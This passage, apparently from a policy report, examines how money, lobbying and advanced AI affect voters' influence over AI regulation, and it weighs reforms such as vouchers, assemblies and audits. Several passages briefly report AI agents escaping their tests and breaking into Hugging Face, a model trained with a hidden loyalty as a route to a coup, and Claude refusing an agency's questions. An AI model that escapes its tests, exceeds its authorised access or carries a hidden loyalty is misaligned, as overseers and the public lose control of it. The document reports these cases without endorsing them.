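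An apparent mistake by the public may also be a difference in values. Achen and Bartels cite a 1987 comparison by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which the public's ranking of environmental threats had little in common with experts' rankings. They treat this as a problem for democratic accountability, and the agency worried that public misperceptions were distorting its priorities. But the psychologist Paul Slovic found that experts' judgements of risk tend to follow expected deaths, while other people also consider whether a danger is catastrophic, unfamiliar or imposed on them. A person can know the death rates and still object more strongly to a risk she didn't choose. Values don't justify the public's ranking when people have the death rates wrong, as many opponents of nuclear power may have done.

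It would make sense for voters and their representatives to choose the goals and for independent experts to estimate the effects, but these tasks are hard to separate in practice. A developer that prefers to deal with a technical committee can call "acceptable risk" an engineering term, and a politician can defend a factual error as a matter of values.

### Costs that fall on people without a vote

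Even a fully informed majority can harm people outside the electorate. Suppose a country's 100 voters would each gain $10 from a lax AI rule, while 300 foreigners would each lose $5. The rule would pass unanimously if people voted for their own gain, even though total losses would exceed total gains by $500. People in most countries have no vote on the laws that govern frontier AI developers in the United States, but an accident there could harm them.

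Children and future people can't vote either, and today's voters won't live to see all the effects of their choices. The usual defence of democracy, that voters correct policies that hurt them, is weak when a policy hurts people other than the voters.

Voters may be more generous than this example assumes. Caplan agrees with political scientists that people mostly support what they think is best for society, not just for themselves, though many probably think only of their own country. Governments can also make treaties that protect outsiders, as they did with CFCs. Some donors to AI safety campaigns say they are protecting future generations, but those generations can't dismiss a donor who misjudges their interests.

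### When would industry influence correct the voters?

Industry influence would correct public error only if companies fought bad rules harder than good ones. Companies judge a rule by what it costs them, so this depends largely on whether they also bear the harm that the rule would prevent.

Suppose a new model would bring its users benefits worth $10 billion and its developer $2 billion in profit, with a 1% chance of an accident that would cause $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is $0.5 billion, so releasing the model is good for the public, and also for the developer even if it has to pay for all the damage. If frightened voters wanted to ban the model, a lobbyist who prevented the ban would benefit them.

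Now suppose the accident would cost $2 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the public would lose $8 billion on average from the release. But a developer worth $100 billion can't pay more than that. Its expected loss is $1 billion, half of its profit, so it would still want to release the model. If voters wanted a ban this time, the same lobbyist would be overriding a correct decision.

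The two interests are therefore closest when harm is limited, falls on the company's own customers and costs the company money through lawsuits or lost sales. They differ most over catastrophes and harm to foreigners or future people, where majorities also need the most help.

Companies that support regulation should face the same test. A developer has no reason to correct voters who overestimate the danger if an overly strict rule would hurt its rivals more. Its executives may also believe what suits them. Caplan's point that people are freer to hold a false belief when others bear its consequences applies to executives as well as to voters.

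## Could advanced AI weaken the power of voters?

The evidence on votes and money comes from countries whose governments need most of their citizens. Citizens work, pay taxes and fight in major wars, so a government that ignores them for long enough risks strikes, lost revenue or revolt. Some researchers argue that governments listen to citizens in large part because they need them, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

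### Why governments need citizens

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, concludes that rich men in nineteenth-century Europe feared revolution, so they gave the vote to poorer people who might use it to tax them. A frightened government can promise to share wealth, but people know it may break the promise once the threat of revolution has passed. The vote makes the promise believable because they can still use it then. Their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) adds that rulers are more likely to give way when repression is expensive, for instance because it would stop the factories.

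Military service may have had a similar effect. In 1918, after millions had spent years fighting or making weapons, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30. But reformers had campaigned for wider voting rights long before the war, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the war contributed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and they would have less to spend.

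In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that a government or company whose revenue comes from AI will stop educating people, employing them or supporting them when they lose their jobs, because it gets no return from doing so. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first and then to lay off more senior staff.

The full argument has five steps:

1. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their work, taxes and military service.
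2. AI will become able to do most of this work, including policing and soldiering, for less than people cost.
3. Governments and companies will replace people with AI, because those that don't will fall behind.
4. The income will go to whoever owns or controls the AI, and governments will come to depend on them instead.
5. Elections, courts and protest won't keep governments responsive once they no longer need their citizens.

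History gives some support to the idea that governments listen to people because they need them, but the rest of the argument is mostly a forecast. A law could in principle protect human jobs in every company at once, so that no company fell behind by keeping its staff. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to turn politicians and public opinion against such a law, and to grow richer still when they succeed.

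*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a big assumption, because AI companies need customers, chip factories and electricity, and large numbers of unemployed people who can still vote might disrupt all three.

A change in who pays taxes could matter well before AI replaces most workers. Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from ten million workers. Losing any one of them would barely affect its budget. If five AI companies paid that 70% in equal shares, each would supply 14% of the government's revenue, and the finance minister would worry about losing any of them. This would add to the structural power that business already has because governments need its investment.

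People might not notice this loss of power while they are getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which people live comfortably on dividends or government payments while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. The arrangement might look like a success for years if judged by how well people live, even though voters could no longer change it.

### What oil wealth suggests

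Some countries are already "rentier states", whose governments get much of their money from a resource such as oil, without needing many of their citizens to work. Drago and Laine expect AI to create similar incentives with higher stakes.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces. He also thought that oil-based growth moves fewer people than other growth into the educated, specialised jobs that help them organise.

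Comparing countries with one another can mislead, though. A government too weak to collect taxes may drill for oil because it needs the money, and may also be more likely to become a dictatorship. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using records going back to 1800. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and some of their results suggested that countries became slightly more democratic.

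Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had taken most of the oil profits until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. When they analysed the years since then separately, they found evidence in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. Choosing a cut-off after seeing the data can produce a pattern by chance, but nationalisation is a good reason, independent of the data, to expect a change then.

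Even if Ross is right, his evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive is stronger than his evidence that it brings down democracies. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. The rich democracies adopting AI look more like Norway than Saudi Arabia.

But Norway still needs its workers. A closer parallel might be Qatar, where foreigners do most of the work and citizens get generous benefits but have little say in government. This suggests rulers may look after people whose work they don't need, while giving them little power. However, Qatar's citizens are a small minority of its population, so these benefits cost less than they would in a large country.

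AI income also differs from oil income because it goes first to private companies, most of them in a few countries, whereas oil-rich governments usually own their oil. A country without a large AI developer could lose wage tax revenue and gain little AI income to replace it.

### Would elections hold anyway?

The political influence of retired people is evidence against the idea that governments listen only to those they need. Most no longer work and none will fight, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions, and politicians who threaten to cut pensions expect to lose votes. Courts can also enforce the rights of citizens who have no job.

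However, pensioners are a minority, and the workers who pay for them have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. If most people stopped working, no large group of workers would be left to strike on behalf of everyone else. Court rulings also depend on officials obeying them, and a leader who ignored the courts would currently need a great many people to cooperate.

Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. This is reassuring for most countries that build or use advanced AI. But all those rich democracies depended on their citizens' work, so we can't tell from their record whether wealth, strong institutions or that dependence protected them.

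### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A government could lose power to AI companies long before it stopped needing its citizens. If a ministry used one company's models to check tax returns and pay benefits, a minister might hesitate to impose the inspection bill on that company.

Such dependence can begin with military software. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that Poland agreed in November 2026 to pay about $300 million over five years for Maven, a battlefield analysis system from the American company Palantir. Poland's defence minister said Poland would keep the servers and data, and that no European company offered anything comparable. The newsletter objects that this doesn't settle who updates the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to leave early. France had announced in June that its domestic intelligence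 service would replace Palantir with a French supplier, so governments can leave at least some of these contracts.

The US Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is a better test because the department already used Anthropic's model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that in February 2026 the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 3 March, the department declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws and barred its products from defence contracts.

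The Department of War told the courts that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

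The courts have disagreed about the two designations. A federal judge in California blocked one in August, calling it "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in the California case concerns threats from an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority in Washington found that the exclusion had nothing to do with Anthropic's public arguments about AI safety.

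In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The exclusion upheld in September remained in force.

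The dispute shows that the American government can still push out a supplier it had trusted with secret work. But the department gave itself until 30 September, almost seven months after the designation, to stop using Anthropic's products, and it had other suppliers. A government with only one capable supplier would have found this much harder. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, though investors still put $81.3 billion into its stock market listing in November.

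A government's power over a company is also different from voters' power over the government or the company. Voters did not decide in an election whether Claude should help with mass surveillance, and they did not elect Anthropic to decide what the military may do. A government could use the same law against a company whose restrictions most voters supported.

### Lobbying at almost no cost

AI could make lobbying cheaper for everyone, but not everyone would necessarily gain equally. In an early test of AI lobbying, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023), John Nay asked a model whether particular bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. It was right about 75% of the time, which made it barely useful, since always answering "no" would have been right about 71% of the time. But the previous model was right only 52% of the time, and current models are far more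 capable.

Citizens can use the same tools. The news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a database that uses AI to help people follow what California's legislators say, how they vote and who gives them money. A small consumer group could use such a tool to find the one amendment that weakens the inspection bill, a task that once required a paid specialist.

An AI assistant makes it easier to learn about a bill, but it doesn't remove the free-rider problem that Olson described. If an assistant cut the time needed to understand a bill from an hour to a minute, many more people would find it worthwhile to look into one that would benefit them by $2. Each person would still have almost no effect on whether the bill passed. The main gain would probably go to people who already care about the issue and could now do more in an evening.

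In a field experiment published in 2023, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 American state legislators, some written by people and others by an AI model. Response rates to the two kinds of email differed by less than two percentage points. Legislators have long been able to treat a carefully written letter as a sign that a voter cares, because writing it took effort. If AI removes that effort, legislators with little time may stop trusting letters and rely more on people they have met, which would favour donors and established lobbyists.

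Even without modern AI, people on both sides of a policy dispute have flooded a government agency with fake comments. New York's attorney general reported in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet rules were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million that opposed the existing rules, and a single college student produced 7.7 million that supported them. With so many fakes, the comments were nearly useless as a guide to what the public wanted.

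### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take control of a country. Today even a dictator relies on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators out of parliament. The legislators voted to end martial law, and the president agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

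AI soldiers or officials might obey one leader without this kind of reluctance. Davidson and colleagues also worry that someone could secretly train a model to serve him, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects. Their argument is about systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as military strategy and hacking.

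Nobody has observed a coup of this kind. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that groups of agents can carry out a serious attack. But breaking into a company's network is very different from running a country, and nobody was using the agents to seize power.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic makes this problem harder. A model that refused unlawful orders might protect a democracy, as reluctant soldiers can. But a model that refused a lawful order could put soldiers' lives at risk, and the appeals court accepted that a supplier is a security risk if its model might do so. Thousands of soldiers and officials now decide whether to obey an order, but with AI a few people could make that decision for every copy of a model.

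### Laws that arrive too late

Voters could keep all their influence and still get poor policy if technology changed faster than the law. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of just over four months using a stricter version of the measure.

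California took about 20 months to go from introducing SB 1047, in February 2024, to signing its weaker replacement, SB 53. If the length of the tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, it would grow 32-fold in that time, or more than 100-fold if it doubled every 89 days. European officials proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

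These comparisons have limits. METR mostly tests software and similar technical tasks, and it considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. A model that can complete a task 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous. A well-written law also may not need to change with each new model.

Slow correction is a different problem from biased correction. Suppose a country needs ten more AI inspectors every month, but its legislature takes 24 months to approve each increase. The country will always be 240 inspectors short, even if no lobbyist ever meets a legislator. If lobbying also removes 30 inspectors, the shortfall will be 270. In general,

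S = gL + b

The shortfall in inspectors depends on how fast the need for them grows, how long the delay lasts, and how much lobbying adds. Ending the lobbying would reduce the shortfall only from 270 to 240. If the technology advanced more slowly and required only one more inspector a month, the delay would leave the country just 24 short, and lobbying would be the bigger problem.

A company that likes the current rules can lobby to delay new ones. But delay isn't always harmful, because rules written too early can soon be out of date.

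### What governments can still make developers do

Agencies that already have the necessary powers can move faster than legislatures. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped their tests, and which of these incidents had happened in Europe.

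Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents, as the law requires. But in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she also said that her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, in which case they can't report it to regulators.

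By early December, the Commission had only asked for information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual sales, or $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover models still in testing, which may give the companies a defence. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test and affects the European market.

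In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether AI companies have harmed or deceived consumers. In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, and then demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reported in early November that the FTC had not taken formal action against either company. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's safety for children. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing practices.

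These cases show that governments can make developers answer questions, but none of the investigations has led to a penalty, so it isn't yet clear that governments can make developers change. Officials may also use these powers selectively. The FTC's chair is an ally of President Trump, whose administration has mostly preferred to leave AI companies alone.

Voters' influence is clearest in Congress, where the November election changed who could compel technology companies to answer requests for records, however much the companies had spent on the campaign. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had asked them for records of their donations to Trump's White House ballroom, but companies often ignored such requests while his party was in the minority. Two days after the election, he warned them that he could issue subpoenas from January, when he takes over an investigative committee, according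 to The Straits Times' *US senator probes tech ballroom donors and FCC chief over records*.

### Signs for and against

| Mechanism | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments stop needing citizens | As revenue shifts from wages to AI profits, governments cut services that most voters want | Wages shrink as a share of income, but policy follows voters as closely as before |
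| Dependence on suppliers | A government drops an investigation after a supplier threatens to leave | Governments fine or replace major suppliers without losing important services |
| Automated lobbying | Officials ignore more letters from the public and change rules more often for business | Small groups win changes that they couldn't previously afford to pursue |
| Seizure of power | Investigators find a hidden loyalty in a widely used model, or a leader replaces disobedient officials with AI | Independent tests keep showing that military and police AI refuses unlawful orders from anyone |
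| Slow correction | Rules repeatedly take effect after developers have moved on to products they don't cover | AI progress slows, or legislatures update rules within months |

Some of this evidence would appear much earlier than the rest. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a steep fall would show up in official statistics while people could still vote on what to do about it. But a secret loyalty in a military AI system might go undetected until someone exploited it.

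## Which reforms bring policy closer to what voters want?

Voters can use the power they still have to limit how much influence money buys. A reform is more promising if it limits an important route of influence, if there is evidence that it works, and if companies and donors can't easily get around it. The evidence is often indirect, because it is easier to count donors or candidates than to measure whose wishes policy follows.

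### Paying for campaigns with public money

Since 2017, Seattle has sent residents four $25 vouchers before each regular city election to make candidates less dependent on rich donors. Residents can give the vouchers to candidates who accept fundraising limits. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle's council races with those in other cities before and after the change (University of Washington, 2022). They found that the vouchers raised the number of donors per race by 350% and the number of candidates by 86%, and that incumbents won much less often.

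In 2025, 45,773 Seattle residents returned democracy vouchers, equal to about 9% of the packets mailed, according to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Candidates received $3.7 million, and the program cost another $1.9 million to run, or 52 cents per dollar received. Voucher users are still whiter, older and richer than the city as a whole, but Sludge (2025) reports that these gaps are much smaller than among cash donors.

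Vouchers don't stop outside groups from spending. Such spending has soared in Seattle, though Grimes (2025) found that it also rose in comparable cities without public funding. Her institute helped design the vouchers and has an interest in defending them, but her comparison is a fair reply to critics who blame the vouchers for the rise. Governments have few ways to respond to outside money. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave publicly funded candidates more money when their opponents or outside groups spent heavily (The American Prospect). All the voucher money in Seattle's 2025 elections came to less than half of what Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in one primary.

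Nobody has shown that vouchers changed Seattle's policies, and public funding may make legislators less representative. *Public Money Talks Too* (Kilborn and Vishwanath, 2022) found that in Arizona, Connecticut and Maine, candidates who relied only on public money were more extreme and further from their districts' views than other candidates. This shows that freeing politicians from donors doesn't necessarily bring them closer to voters. The result may not apply to vouchers, though, because those states mostly give qualifying candidates a lump sum, while Seattle's candidates have to keep persuading residents to give them vouchers.

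### Limits on donations

*Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (Fordham, 2025) cites a 2010 poll in which 80% of Americans opposed the *Citizens United* ruling, but US courts decide which limits on political money survive. Nearly 75% of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to super PACs, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Dinner Table Action et al. v. Schneider et al*. A federal judge blocked the cap in July 2025, before the case reached the appeals court.

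The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling on party spending makes the cap harder to defend. According to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court rejected donors' "undue influence" as a reason for limits. Lawrence Lessig's defence of the cap could still work, because it relies on the risk of bribery instead.

Montana is trying another approach, a ban on corporate election spending. *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues* (Thomas, 2026) reports that about 65% of voters approved the ban, I-194, in November 2026, and that no organised campaign opposed it once it was on the ballot. Its supporters argue that states create corporations and can therefore decline to give them the power to spend on elections. In *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending*, the law firm Holtzman Vogel says the measure clearly conflicts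 with *Citizens United*. Hawaii's nearly identical law already faces at least two lawsuits.

Even if the law survives, rich individuals can still spend their own money on elections. UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending* gives the example of Elon Musk, who could spend in Montana although Tesla could not. A national version would have stopped Anthropic's $20 million gift if the money was for elections, but not the personal donations from Greg Brockman and Marc Andreessen that funded the other side. A ban on corporate money can therefore favour the side with more billionaire donors.

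Limiting corporate spending might have little effect on policy, since the two studies of *Citizens United* found that allowing such spending changed state taxes slightly or not at all. In Europe, the one broad test of disclosure rules found no clear link between them and the gap between rich and poor.

### Lobbying registers and waiting periods

American lobbying reports omit which officials a company met and what it wanted. Since 2015, Ireland has required lobbyists to report three times a year whom they contacted, about what, and what result they were seeking. A similar rule in Washington would show whether a developer that praises the inspection bill in public is asking senators to remove the penalties.

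Disclosing lobbying helps only if someone reads the disclosures and voters care. Companies may also respond by moving their lobbying to think tanks or to employees who fall below the reporting threshold.

Waiting periods before former legislators can lobby limit the value of their personal connections. Former US senators may not lobby Congress for two years after leaving office, and former House members may not for one. But they can advise a lobbying firm's clients from the day they leave, as long as someone else contacts Congress. Tom Daschle, a former Senate leader, advised clients this way for about a decade before he registered as a lobbyist in 2016.

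Former Senate staffers lost 24% of their lobbying revenue when the senator they had worked for left office, so a lobbying ban that lasted until most of their contacts had left government could remove much of what clients pay for. A one-year ban only delays when former staffers can start selling their connections. But an engineer may refuse to work for an AI regulator if a long ban would keep her from returning to her profession for five years.

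### Experts who work for the public

In 1972, Congress created its own technical advisory office, the Office of Technology Assessment, to explain what new technologies might do and what the options were. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting Congress's budget. The office cost about $22 million a year, or somewhat over $40 million in today's money. That is about twice what Meta would spend on federal lobbying in a year at its latest rate.

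Public experts make officials less dependent on developers for information. If a developer says that inspections would take a year, an expert with no shares in the company can check the claim. The effect on policy is hard to measure, and no study has shown that closing the office moved laws away from what voters wanted.

Government AI institutes now do some of this work. Britain founded the first in November 2023. Its staff test frontier models, but only with the developers' agreement, and the institute can't block a release. A company that dislikes its findings could offer less access next time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) generally doubts that governments can regulate AI well, but says that the British and American institutes have by most accounts hired capable people. He worries more about budgets. The American agency that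 enforces export controls on AI chips was short of money and used outdated computer systems, even though both parties supported it.

### Media and platform rules

Limits on media ownership make it harder for one person to suppress a story. They do less to constrain chatbots and social media feeds, because one company can use these to reach millions of people without owning a newspaper.

The European Union has tried transparency. Its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms explain how they rank posts and give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. If the rules work, researchers could study what a platform shows a whole population instead of recruiting a few thousand users. It is too early to know whether this will change what platform owners do.

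Transparency rules can also backfire. When EU rules on political advertising took effect in October 2025, Google and Meta stopped running political ads in the EU, which probably hurts unknown candidates more than famous ones.

### How a citizens' assembly works

Suppose a government asked an assembly to settle the terms of the inspection bill. It would go through four steps.

1. Selection by lot. Organisers write to thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw about 100 members from those who volunteer, so that the group matches the country in age, sex, region, education and sometimes opinion.
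2. Hearings. Over several weekends, members question developers, independent researchers, and people the technology might harm. An advisory group from several sides checks that the evidence is balanced.
3. Deliberation. Members discuss the evidence at small tables with a trained facilitator, who keeps confident speakers from dominating, and ask for more evidence if they need it.
4. Recommendation. Members vote on specific proposals, often by secret ballot, and publish the results with their reasons.

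A citizens' assembly gives members a reason to learn, because one vote in 100 has a real effect on the recommendation, and the organisers usually pay them for their time. Members don't need campaign donations, and a lobbyist can't know who they will be until the draw.

The draw isn't perfectly random, because most people decline. Climate Assembly UK invited 30,000 households in 2019, and fewer than 6% replied that they were willing. Organisers can correct for age and education, but not easily for how much people enjoy discussing policy. Whoever writes the question and picks the witnesses also has a lot of influence.

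### What happened to the recommendations

Ireland has the best record. In 2013 a convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chairman voted by 79% for same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A second assembly, of 99 citizens and a judge, spent five weekends on abortion. It voted by 64% to allow abortion for any reason, and in a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. The two results were close, so the assembly seems to have been a good guide to what the public would accept after a long debate.

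Irish governments ignored many other recommendations, such as lowering the voting age to 16. In March 2024 voters rejected two amendments on family and care that grew out of another assembly, with 74% voting against one of them. The government had weakened the assembly's wording on care, so the result doesn't clearly show what voters thought of the original proposal.

President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but he broke part of that promise. The members made 149 proposals in June 2020, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends. Ministers and parliament weakened others. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights where a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. In early 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of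 10 on average.

The industries that the French proposals would have hurt could wait and lobby the ministers and legislators who handled the assembly's recommendations, rather than try to influence the assembly itself. An assembly therefore protects a decision from lobbying only if it is quickly followed by a step such as a referendum or a vote that politicians have to explain.

### Deliberations on AI

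Governments have consulted groups of citizens on AI, mostly without binding results. In 2024, Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents for their views on AI in Europe, and officials received their report as advice. In Taiwan, about 450 citizens met in March 2024 to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate famous people. Within months, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. The fraud was already unpopular, so a law might have passed without the discussion.

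AI companies have run their own public consultations. Meta paid for a 2023 forum with Stanford University in which about 1,500 people from four countries discussed how chatbots should behave. The same year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained a test model on the results and found it less biased than a comparable model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later added one idea from the consultation, on disability, to the principles for its commercial product. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to advise it.

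These projects may have improved products, but they did little to give the public power over the companies. Each company chose what to ask the public and could ignore the answers. The companies asked how a chatbot should talk about politics or treat its users, rather than whether they should release their next model or whether the state should inspect it.

### Going around the legislature

In about half of American states, citizens can put a law on the ballot, which limits the power of committees, donors and lobbyists to keep a popular proposal from a vote. In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), the economist John Matsusaka compared opinion and policy on ten issues in all 50 states. Policy matched the majority's wishes 59% of the time, and was about 18 percentage points more likely to match in states that allow initiatives. States with initiatives may differ in other ways, and some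 earlier studies found no effect, but Matsusaka measured the relevant outcome, whether policy matches what most voters want.

Companies can also use ballot initiatives to pass laws that favor them. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22 in California, which exempted their drivers from a law that would have made many of them employees. It won 59% of the vote, and the legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend it. An AI developer could write a weak inspection law, call it a safety act and make it just as hard to amend.

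Opponents can also fight an initiative before and after the vote. According to News From The States, business groups unsuccessfully asked Montana's Supreme Court to keep I-194 off the ballot. The state's Republican legislature can still amend or repeal it. Initiatives are better suited to simple questions, such as whether to allow a data centre, than to 40 pages of rules on inspectors' access. They also don't exist at the federal level.

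### Private regulators for AI

Dean Ball, whom the AI Policy Institute had asked to help write its 2024 poll, warns that interest groups could capture a central AI regulator. He expects AI developers to influence any such regulator, but he worries at least as much about doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens. If one agency controls AI, all of them know where to lobby. A lawyers' association might ask the agency to require that a lawyer check every legal answer a chatbot gives.

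Ball would instead have a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer every year. In return, victims couldn't sue the developer for harm caused by people who misused its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would review the private bodies and could revoke their licences. California's SB 813 proposed something similar.

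Developers could shop for the most lenient body, and bodies could relax their standards to attract them. To prevent this, Ball proposes that if a body's licence is revoked for negligence, every developer it certified loses legal protection. Careful developers should therefore avoid careless bodies.

That may not be enough. Suppose a lenient body saves a developer $20 million a year, legal protection is worth $300 million, and the body has a 3% chance each year of losing its licence. The developer's expected loss is $9 million a year, so it chooses the lenient body. The chance of revocation would have to rise above about 7% before it chose differently. And if all the large developers joined the same body, a commission might be afraid to revoke its licence, because that would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

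Companies could capture the private bodies in other ways too. Ball thinks at least some of the expertise would probably have to come from the industry. He suggests requiring staff to sell their shares, limiting the proportion with industry experience, and keeping recent industry employees off the boards. He would set few rules for how the bodies work, so the public might not get to comment on a draft standard as it can on a federal rule. The president and Congress, whom developers already lobby, would choose the members of his commission.

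Unlike Ball's scheme, a public regulator can apply the same rule to every developer, including those that would rather not take part, and elected politicians can dismiss its leaders. But Ball's criticisms of public regulators are serious, because public agencies adopt new technology slowly and depend on legislators for money.

Mandatory independent audits are a compromise in which the law would require every large developer to pass an audit, and private firms with technical staff would do the work. The best evidence on how to arrange this comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo and colleagues report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and spot-checked their work.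 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

An AI model is harder to measure than smoke, and few people are qualified to audit one. But Ball's proposal lets the company choose its own examiner, and the experiment tested that exact weakness. A legislature could keep his competing private bodies, make audits compulsory and let a public office assign the auditors.

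### Which reforms to try first

This ranking, from strongest evidence to weakest, is a judgement. The audit experiment is the most rigorous study, but it measured honest reporting, while Matsusaka measured whether policy matched what the majority wanted.

| Reform | Evidence | How soon | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot initiatives | Fairly good on policy | Next election, where states allow them | Voters |
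| Mandatory audits by assigned auditors | Strong, but from factories | Two or three years | Legislature |
| Citizens' assemblies | Good in Ireland, mixed elsewhere | About a year | Government or legislature |
| Campaign vouchers | Good on donors and candidates, none on policy | One or two elections | Voters or legislature |
| Public technical experts | Plausible, hardly measured | Months, where an institute exists | Legislature, through the budget |
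| Platform transparency | Too early to tell | Already law in the EU | Legislature |
| Registers and waiting periods | Weak | About a year | Legislature |
| Donation limits | Weak | Blocked or in court in the US | Voters or legislature, then judges |
| Licensed private AI regulators | Untested | Two or three years | Legislature |

Giving more money to an existing AI institute would be quickest, and a government can usually convene an assembly without a new law.

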